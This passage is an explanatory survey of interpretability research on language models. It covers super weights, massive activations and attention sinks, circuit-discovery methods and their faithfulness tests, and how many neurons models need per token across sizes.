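The most extreme case is a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights. Perplexity rose from 5.7 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Zeroing 7,000 other weights, some of them larger, lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%.

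Super weights are in the MLP of an early layer, and each is one entry of the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had at most three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the published locations. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to nearly 48,000. In five other models, zeroing the suspected super weights had no effect, and they concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. That may be true, but this experiment doesn't show it, because they chose those weights by size alone. Yu and colleagues had found that the super weight needn't be the largest, and had located it by the activation it produces.

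A model can also be trained to compensate for the loss of its super weight. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting OLMo-1B's super weight and training a small patch to one row of weights, which recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch spread the missing weight's function over other weights rather than recreating the weight.

### From one weight to an attention sink

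Much of a super weight's effect comes from a very large number that it puts into the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found these numbers in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and named them massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers in the stream at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest exceeds 2,000, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations occur at two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. One of them is coordinate 2533, where this model's super weight also writes.

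Researchers have since worked out most of the steps between the weight and its effects. The account below mainly follows *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026).

1. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. The early attention layers therefore transform it in the same way whatever text follows, which turns its vector towards a particular direction. In the seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.
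2. An early MLP layer reacts strongly to that direction. In Llama-style models, a neuron's activation is roughly the product of two readings of the stream. When both readings pick up the same direction, the product grows with the square of the signal. The super weight multiplies this already large activation and adds the result to one coordinate. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the layer's input controls whether this happens.
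3. The large value stays in the stream, because later layers mostly add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller. One or a few layers near the end cancel it.
4. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales each token's vector to a fixed length. This makes the first token's vector almost the same in every text, since the massive values take up nearly all of the length.
5. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with each earlier one. The first token now always looks the same, and many heads have learned to give it a high weight. It becomes an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention despite being uninformative.

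A numerical example illustrates the fourth step. A vector with 4,096 entries, all equal to 0.2, has a length of 12.8. Normalisation rescales it to a length of 64, so every entry becomes 1. If one entry is instead 2,000, the vector's length is almost exactly 2,000. Normalisation then shrinks that entry to 64 and the others to 0.0064, which nearly erases whatever the others encoded about the token.

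Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. The first token is a harmless place to put that weight because what heads copy from it is small and nearly constant. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. They found that 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B did, or about 1,014 of 1,024. The order of events also fits the account. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama.

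This helps explain why removing a single number, the massive activation, does so much harm. Without it, the first token looks ordinary after normalisation, and heads that would have attended mainly to that token should spread their attention over the others. They then copy unneeded information into the residual stream and no longer add their usual constant. This happens in most layers, at most positions and on every input, and the errors carry over from each layer to the next.

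Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that massive activations matter only as constants. When they set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, perplexity became too large to compute, but when they set them to their average values, it stayed at 5.47. These activations would therefore rank among the most important in the model under zero ablation and as irrelevant under mean ablation.

Keystone neurons behave differently from massive activations. Ji and colleagues replaced the activations of the 90 keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their averages over a response, and the model still scored 0 on everything, so at least some of these neurons must carry a signal that changes from token to token. The two groups may overlap very little, both for this reason and because the search for keystone neurons averaged over response tokens, while massive activations mostly occur at the start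 of the prompt.

The account of super weights is also incomplete. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight but restored the massive activation, average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy. Perplexity recovered much less, falling from 1,211 to 721. Training reduces the logarithm of perplexity, and on that measure the restoration undid only about a tenth of the damage. The super weight also affects the same coordinate at other tokens, which could account for some of the remaining damage.

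### Indispensable but not specialised

Zeroing the 90 keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cuts its maths score from 49.6% to 0, while zeroing 90 random neurons leaves it at 48.6%. The knowledge, programming and multilingual scores also fall to 0, so the drop in maths is not good evidence for a maths mechanism. A researcher who had tested only maths problems would seem to have excellent evidence for one, even with the random control.

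A drop on one task therefore indicates specialisation only if performance on unrelated tasks holds up. Even that may not be enough, because some tasks are more fragile than others. When Ji and colleagues zeroed 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B, its maths score fell from 94% to 64%, while its knowledge score stayed at 82%. A random set is unlikely to be specialised for maths. The maths score probably fell more because maths problems need long chains of reasoning, in which one mistake can spoil the answer. When comparing copying with arithmetic, Huang allowed for this by checking whether random sets produced as large a gap between the two tasks. A second set that damages the other task and spares the first is even better evidence, since fragility alone can't explain both patterns.

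The scoring method also affects how much ability a model appears to lose. Zeroing OLMo-7B's super weights raised its perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, but Subramanian and colleagues found that its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 73% to 61%. They checked which of the offered answers the model assigned the highest probability, so it didn't have to write anything. If it had needed to write out its answers, it would probably have scored close to 0, and the test would have missed the knowledge it still had. Control tasks should therefore include some that a model can pass without generating text.

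### Do small networks develop them?

Gu and colleagues found attention sinks even in Pythia-14M, a language model with only 14 million weights. In a model of about 60 million weights that they trained, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. The sinks disappeared when there was too little training data and the model overfitted. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that sinks grow stronger with model size across the Llama 3.1 family, from the 8B model with 1,024 heads to the 405B model with 16,128.

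Massive activations are less distinct in small models. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied the Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and small models of their own. The gap between the largest activation and the median widened with size. In their 51-million-weight model, the largest activations were not clearly separated from the rest, and removing the top one changed the scale of the token's vector by only about 5%. Several coordinates together set that scale, so the model did not depend on a single large value.

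Size may not be the only reason, because McClendon and colleagues trained their models for much less time than the Pythia models were trained. In Pythia-410M, the top few activations started close to the others and separated from them gradually over 143,000 training steps, so a small network trained for longer might develop the same pattern. The usual definition of a massive activation, a value above 100 and about 1,000 times the median, can also miss the small-model version.

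The number of keystone neurons shows no consistent trend with model size. In the table, it rises from 57 in the smaller Qwen2.5 model to 966 in the larger one, but falls from 387 to 126 between the smaller and larger Qwen3 models. The smallest model that Ji and colleagues tested has half a billion weights, far more than any toy model.

A typical toy model, with one or two layers and a synthetic task, may lack these components. A one-layer transformer can't use the mechanism described above, because no attention layer comes after the MLP to read the massive activation. Small heads may also prevent the mechanism from forming. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7B-style model and found that the share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 4% when they reduced each head from 128 dimensions to 8.

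This doesn't necessarily make a toy model misleading, because a network can often do the same task as well without these components. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation in another version of their model, which cut its largest activation from 3,818 to 92. Perplexity stayed at about 10, and 42% of heads still had sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-2 by giving each head a learned constant to attend to. Massive activations did not form, and performance was unchanged. A finished network can therefore be unable to work without a component that the task doesn't require, since a network trained with a slightly different design can do the task without it.

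A toy model's design depends on whether the large model's mechanism uses these components as more than a constant background. GPT-2's massive activations sit at the first token, and Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running when they tested their 26 heads, so the circuit probably still had its usual attention sinks. A toy version would need some substitute, such as a learned constant for idle heads. Without one, its heads would have to attend elsewhere when they have nothing to copy, and training might produce a different mechanism from GPT-2's.

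## Experiments that keep only a few components

Keystone neurons show the limits of removal experiments. A model can fail a task without certain components because everything it does depends on them. In a second kind of experiment, the researcher keeps a proposed circuit, ablates everything else, and measures how much of the behaviour survives.

Keeping a few components and ablating the rest is a harder test to pass than removing those few. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of five components, each of which uses the previous one's output. Removing any one of them breaks the behaviour, so a researcher who has found only one will see a large effect. Keeping only that one and ablating the other four does not preserve the behaviour. Ablating everything outside a circuit also means that information about the input can only pass through the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that when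 researchers instead insert a circuit's activations into a failing run, the inserted information can still reach the output through components outside the circuit.

A circuit can still pass while a duplicate elsewhere does the same job, so researchers check completeness as well.

### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues ran both tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using a subject-verb agreement task with four sentence templates. In the shortest, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Two of the others put words between the subject and its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have". Each sentence has a partner whose subject differs in number, so the other verb form is correct. The score is the logit difference between the two forms.

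For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs to rank the model's neurons by their estimated effect on the score. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, replaced every other neuron's activation with its average, and measured the result on 40 new pairs. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect.

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so 200 is about 0.04% of them. The share is even smaller if the same neuron at two positions in the text counts as two items, as it does in the study. "The secretaries near the cars" takes up six positions, including a marker for the start of the text, which makes about 2.8 million items, and 200 is about 0.007% of those.

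The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the attention heads were not among the candidates and kept running. In the "secretaries" template, many of the top neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. Those at "cars", the last word before the verb, are mostly in the final layers and respond to whether the verb is singular or plural. Only attention heads can carry the information from "secretaries" to "cars". Wang and colleagues did the opposite in their indirect-object experiment, ablating heads and leaving the MLP layers alone. A toy model would need both attention heads and MLP layers.

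The neurons also have many connections. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections, or roughly 100 per neuron, to reach 80% faithfulness. A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand, which is one reason some researchers train models to have few connections from the start.

### Before and after the down projection

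Earlier studies had concluded that neurons make poor units for circuits, partly because they treated the outputs of an MLP layer as its neurons. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B first computes 14,336 activations, one for each neuron. A matrix called the down projection then multiplies each activation by that neuron's fixed vector and adds up the results, which gives the 4,096 outputs that enter the residual stream.

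Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs, at similar faithfulness and completeness. The ratio was the same in Gemma 2 2B, and circuits built from activations were also much smaller in Gemma 2 9B.

Their explanation is that each activation goes through a nonlinear function separately, which makes training more likely to give a single neuron a distinct job. Each output number is a sum over all the neurons, and nothing in the design makes an individual output meaningful. If one neuron signals that the subject is plural, its fixed vector will usually change most of the 4,096 outputs a little. A researcher can preserve that signal by keeping one activation, but may have to keep thousands of outputs to do the same.

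By this measure, the neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the model's activations and leaves an error that nobody can interpret.

### How the ranking works

Ablating millions of items one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated all the effects together from gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the score changes as a neuron's activation changes, and a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every neuron. For each pair of sentences,

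attribution = (activation on the original − activation on its partner) × gradient

A neuron ranks high only if its activation depends on the subject's number and also affects the verb. A neuron with the same activation on both sentences scores 0, however much the model depends on it. The ranking therefore leaves out constant signals like massive activations, but mean ablation preserves them during the test.

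A gradient describes only small changes, so it can be misleading. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation up to 2 and then stops rising. If the activation is 0 on one sentence and 4 on the other, the neuron adds 1.0 to the score. But the gradient at 4 is 0, so the neuron's attribution would be 0. Integrated gradients, an older method, fixes this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. Here the average is 0.25, and 4 × 0.25 gives the correct 1.0. The drawback is that each point needs its own backward pass. Arora and colleagues used ten points.

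Their preferred method, RelP, needs only one. It treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers while computing the gradient. For example, it holds each head's attention weights at their values for that sentence. One nonlinearity remains, because a Llama neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. For a product such as x × x, the input times the gradient is twice the output. At x = 3, the output is 9, but the input times the gradient is 3 × 6 = 18. RelP corrects for this by halving the gradient at these multiplications.

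The circuit of about 200 neurons came from RelP. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits to perform as well. The researchers used the simplified model only to rank neurons and tested the circuits on the original model, so a poor approximation could make them choose the wrong neurons but couldn't directly raise a circuit's score.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

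A model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas by first working out that the state is Texas and then recalling that its capital is Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this example in Claude with attribution graphs, diagrams of how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers and to the answer.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a graph. The researcher first trains transcoders, networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features from a large dictionary. The researcher then fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one prompt. This makes each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier features, so the researcher can calculate every contribution exactly.

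The transcoders don't reproduce the MLP outputs perfectly, so the graph includes error nodes for the difference, which it leaves unexplained. If a large share of the flow towards the answer starts at error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms. The full graph is too dense to read, so users prune it. In one example from Hanna and colleagues, the pruned graph keeps enough nodes to account for 80% of the influence on the answer. The method fixes the attention weights, so attribution graphs also tend to miss features that affect the answer by changing where heads attend.

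Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method selected 257 neurons (about 0.06%), and they picked 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups that matched the categories in the Claude study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Using neurons removes the need for error nodes, but the problem with attention remains because RelP also fixes the attention weights.

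They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups (all but "state"), usually in a way that fitted the group's name. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model give the capital of another state. The researchers also steered a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this type, and could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

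The steering results are good evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step, because steering should not make a model that recalls "Austin" directly from "Dallas" switch to another state's capital. They are weaker evidence that the circuit is small. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, knowing which categories the earlier study had found, and a multiplier of −4 changes an activation far more than ablation does. The researchers also did not show that the 23 neurons could produce the answer with all other neurons ablated, as the 200 neurons could for agreement.

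### The score depends on the kind of ablation

Faithfulness scores can change a great deal with details of the test, so a score near 100% is less informative than it sounds. The original study of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The study described the circuit as connections between heads at particular positions in the text, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the individual connections outside the circuit, which fits the description better, and got a median score well over 100%.

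The circuit's scores were also lower when they ignored positions, and rose as they averaged over more reference sentences for mean ablation. Scores were higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first than on those that mention it second. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared used the same methods.

A circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether the experiment keeps whole components or only selected connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. The stricter test kept only the connections that their search had selected. The looser test kept all of a component's outgoing connections if the search had selected at least one, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

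The reply is that different kinds of ablation test different things, so researchers should choose the kind that fits their question. An earlier study had found that three automatic search methods missed part of the correct circuit in two small compiled transformers, including the one that computes the proportion of x's. That study had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but the search methods used resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

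The agreement result should be read the same way. Mean ablation probably preserves the model's general prediction that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons determine which of two forms that verb takes. Arora and colleagues also tried zero ablation in an experiment that ranked neurons without the partner sentences, and activations still gave smaller circuits than the alternatives. The advantage of activations over outputs is therefore fairly robust, but the figure of 200 comes from one version of the test.

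### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 subnetworks computed XOR perfectly.

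Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. When the researchers assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to the neurons, an average of 536 assignments were consistent with a circuit's activations. The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

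A complete list of everything a small network computes may still be compatible with many accounts of how it gets the answer. This is a problem for the case for toy models, which rests partly on being able to work out a small network's mechanism in full. How serious the problem is in language models is less clear, since nobody can check every subnetwork in them.

Makou and colleagues studied how models continue a repeated sequence. After A B C D, some other words and A B C again, the model should predict D. They made versions of the task with common and rare words, and ran an automatic search that removes a connection whenever resampling it barely changes the model's output. They ran the search three times for each combination of five models and five sets of words, which gave 75 circuits.

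Circuits in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights, contained about 410 of its 1,324 connections (31%). Circuits in the largest, which has 1.4 billion weights, contained about 2,260 of 80,581 (2.8%). From the smallest model to the largest, the number of connections in a circuit rose more than fivefold, while their share of the total fell by a factor of 11.

Two circuits for the same model were often very different. In the largest model, even two runs with words of similar frequency had only 39% of their combined connections in common. Yet the circuits seemed to do the same thing. Connections found with one set of words improved performance on the other sets by 81% to 97% as much as on their own set, depending on the model. If the connections found only with rare words were specialised for rare words, they should have helped little with common ones.

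The circuits also shared a core set of connections. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for most sets of words recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The familiar pairing of previous-token heads with induction heads was almost entirely shared. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results in all five models.

Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, to check that they could detect different mechanisms where they existed. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. In those six, the search found circuits that differed both in what they did and in their connections.

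These results suggest that much of the variation comes from redundancy. When either of two connections is enough, the search keeps one more or less arbitrarily. Researchers can deal with this by repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points here. A toy model also need not contain every connection in a published circuit, because many of them have substitutes.

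### Random networks and lucky neurons

A more basic worry is that a method might find a convincing circuit where there is no mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects studies in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of randomly initialised neural networks, which have learned nothing. These methods include sparse autoencoders and some of the causal methods used to find circuits.

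Ranking neurons by gradient has the same problem. A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and even in a random network, some of them will have large effects on any given output, so it is unsurprising when patching the top few changes the answer.

The problem can extend to faithfulness and completeness. Suppose a network has 100,000 neurons, and each adds a random amount to a logit difference, positive or negative, with a typical size of 0.01. The total will often be around 3 by chance. When it is 3, the 90 neurons with the largest positive contributions (0.09%) also add up to about 3, so the rest add up to about 0. The 90 neurons then have perfect scores, a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, even though there is no mechanism to find.

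Comparing the 90 neurons with random sets of the same size would not reveal the mistake, because random sets would score close to 0 and the chosen set would easily outscore them. Such comparisons are still a necessary control, and all 75 circuits in the Pythia experiment outscored 100 random sets of connections. But a set chosen for its large effects should outscore random sets even if it was selected from noise.

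Testing on held-out inputs is a better safeguard. If the contributions are accidents of particular sentences, the chosen neurons will do badly on new ones. If the contributions are fixed, so that some neurons always favour "are", they will help with plural subjects and hurt equally with singular ones, and the two effects will cancel out in a test with both kinds. Arora and colleagues measured their circuits on sentences they had not used for the ranking, so accidents of particular sentences are unlikely to explain the result.

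If a circuit captures a real mechanism, its score should level off near the whole model's as the circuit grows. In the noise example, the top 1,000 neurons would instead add up to about 27, nine times the whole network's score. One benchmark averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so scores above 1 count against a method as much as scores below it. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to five of the benchmark's tasks, which use connections between heads and MLP layers rather than single neurons. The average distance was 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random choices.

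The most direct check is to run the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the model, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. This can take little compute, since twenty randomised copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% level. Researchers can also randomise just one block of the network, or use an early training checkpoint, to answer more specific questions. For agreement, the test would show how many neurons it takes to reproduce an untrained network's logit difference. If that also took about 200 neurons, researchers could learn little from the circuit's small size about what training had produced.

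Researchers can also formally test the properties claimed for a circuit. Shi and colleagues did this for six published circuits, two of which came from transformers compiled from known programs. To test equivalence, they check whether the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often. To test independence, they remove the circuit and check whether the full model's scores still predict those of the remaining network. To test minimality, they add random, presumably useless connections to the circuit and check whether removing any of the original connections matters as little as removing an added one.

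| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating earlier text (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, so the tests can identify a true circuit. None of the four circuits from trained models passed them all. A circuit that kept 87% of the logit difference on every sentence would nearly always give the right answer, but it would fail the equivalence test because the full model's logit difference would always be larger. Failing the independence test is more serious for the toy-model argument, because it means the rest of the model still carries information relevant to the task.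 The minimality failures suggest that some circuits are larger than necessary. In two cases, Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

### From one template to other text

Held-out sentences usually have the same form as the ones used to find the circuit. For example, the 40 new pairs in the agreement experiment followed the same templates as the 300 training pairs. The results on these new pairs show that the circuit works for other words, but sentences with a different structure might depend on other neurons.

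Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how well circuits transfer between versions of a task. They made 32 versions of four tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version in up to three models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested it on related versions. They counted a transfer as a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than the measurement noise.

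Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs of versions (32%), in one direction in 86 (63%), and in neither in 7 (5%). The task made a large difference. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred both ways in all 9 pairs, while those for the indirect-object task did so in only 3 of 21. In another task, the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

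One-way transfer is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because Makou and colleagues also found lopsided transfer between common and rare words, where the mechanism seemed to be the same and one circuit was larger. The seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions are better evidence, since neither circuit could have contained everything the other needed.

Combining several templates in one dataset doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and searched for a single circuit. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately. But each separate circuit scored close to 0 on the other task, and 98% of the mixed circuit's connections were in at least one of them. The search had combined two mechanisms, and nobody could have told this from the high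 score on the mixed data.

For subject-verb agreement, researchers would need to find a circuit for each sentence template separately and test it on the others. A toy model trained on "The secretaries near the cars" could be a reasonable testbed for sentences of that form. To use it to study agreement in general, researchers would need evidence that the large model uses the same mechanism for other forms, such as sentences where the verb comes before its subject ("Where are the keys?").

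## How many neurons a model needs for each token

The agreement and indirect-object circuits are each specific to a task that researchers chose. Another kind of measurement uses ordinary text instead of a chosen task. At every token, researchers keep only the most active neurons in each layer, set the others to zero, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.

Researchers usually express this as a rise in the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. If a model's loss is 2.0, its perplexity is about 7.4. A 2.9% rise takes the loss to 2.058 and the perplexity to about 7.8, so the model predicts the next token slightly less well.

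### One model at Goodfire

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Goodfire, 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs for each token. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer (7.8%) at each token, the loss rose by 2.9%.

They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This matters for Cammarata's claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately), because that figure depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one includes.

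Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so the 4,096 neurons are only part of the layer. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Some of these models, including this one, also have a shared expert that processes every token.

Tigges and colleagues removed neurons only from the experts the router had picked and left the shared expert intact. The figure of 7.8% therefore excludes the shared expert, where one would expect to find neurons that every token needs.

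*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply published later in November 2026 by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), added the shared expert back into the count. It found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. This fits a shared expert of roughly 510 neurons, all of them kept, since (320 + 510) / (4,096 + 510) is 18%. But keeping the whole shared expert is unnecessary, because some of its neurons are weak too. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them for the same loss, or about 550 per layer, which is 70% more than 320 but still a small part of the layer.

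The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Expert neurons tend to activate most strongly on only a few distinct tokens, but inneratom-ai saw this only when measuring each neuron on the tokens that the router sends to it. A neuron that receives only computer code can't respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of the selectivity. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on that model.

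### Twenty-three models

To find out how the number of neurons needed for each token changes with model size, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense models, which run every neuron on every token.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Google's Gemma 3 family covers the widest range:

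| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | about 37,000 | about 1,333,000 | × 36 |
| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | × 0.57 |
| Number needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 | × 20.5 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. The share would have had to fall to about 1% for the number to stay at 14,000.

The rise was smaller in the other families, partly because they cover a narrower range of sizes. The last column below is adjusted for this, assuming steady growth between the smallest and largest model.

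| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | × 20.5 | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | × 6.1 | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | × 2.3 | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | × 1.4 | 18% |

The families still differ a good deal. Granite 8B needs about 60% more neurons per token than OLMo 7B, which is nearly the same size, so a model's design or training matters as well as its size. The larger of two mixture-of-experts Granite models also needs more neurons per token than the smaller one, mostly because it has more layers.

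The test may exaggerate the rise because its limit is a percentage of each model's own loss, and larger models start with a lower loss. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. The better model therefore has to stay closer to its original predictions, which takes more neurons. If the absolute limit were the same for every model, the number of neurons needed would probably rise less with model size, and the share would fall more. However, this seems unlikely to account for a twentyfold rise.

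### Other ways of counting

An earlier study, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025), found much the same pattern using a different rule and a different test. Its rule keeps the smallest set of neurons whose absolute activations add up to a chosen fraction of the layer's total. Suppose a layer has five neurons with activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10. If the fraction is 0.8, the rule keeps the first two neurons and zeroes the other three. The rule keeps more neurons in a layer whose activity is spread evenly than in one dominated by a few neurons.

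They then looked for the smallest share of neurons with which a model retained 99% of its average accuracy on nine benchmarks. They report shares, and multiplying these by the number of neurons in each model gives the counts:

| Gemma 3 model | MLP neurons | Needed, base model | Needed, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 180,000 | 49.8% (89,000) | 50.0% (90,000) |
| 4B | 348,000 | 41.4% (144,000) | 37.2% (129,000) |
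| 12B | 737,000 | 30.5% (225,000) | 21.2% (157,000) |
| 27B | 1,333,000 | 25.9% (345,000) | 16.0% (213,000) |

A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. Instruction tuning made little difference to the number of neurons needed in the smallest model but cut the number in the largest by more than a third. The number therefore depends on training as well as size, though it rises with model size in both columns.

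Much of the rise comes from depth. The base 1B model has 26 layers and needs about 3,400 neurons in each, while the 27B model has 62 layers and needs about 5,600 in each. The larger model therefore has 2.4 times as many layers and needs 1.6 times as many neurons per layer. A toy model with one or two layers differs from a large model in both its depth and the number of neurons it needs per layer.

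In the Qwen2.5 family, the number of neurons needed for each token rises from about 62,000 in the 0.5B model (53.5% of its neurons) to 608,000 in the 32B model (34.3%), but it doesn't rise at every step. The 3B model needs 114,000 (28.8%), slightly fewer than the 124,000 (49.5%) in the 1.5B model, and the 14B model needs fewer than the 7B. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute the family's irregular shares to the uneven way its depth and width grow.

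These counts are upper limits. Both studies rank neurons by activation, but a strongly active neuron may add only a short vector to the residual stream, or one that does not affect later layers. A better ranking could reach the same accuracy with fewer neurons. Zeroing the weak neurons also removes any constant signal they supply together, whereas mean ablation would preserve it.

In some models, neurons use a function called ReLU, or its square, which turns every negative input into exactly zero, so no rule is needed for deciding which activations are weak enough to drop. *BitSparse* (2026) reports the share of exact zeros in two such models. In a model with 162 million weights, about half the activations were zero at the start of training, and the share quickly rose to 82%, leaving 18% of neurons active. In Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion weights, 92.7% were zero, leaving 7.3% active.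 The large model still has more active neurons per token if it has over 2.5 times as many neurons in total, which is very likely because it has about 50 times as many weights. The two models also have different designs, so size may not be the only reason for the difference in the share of zeros.

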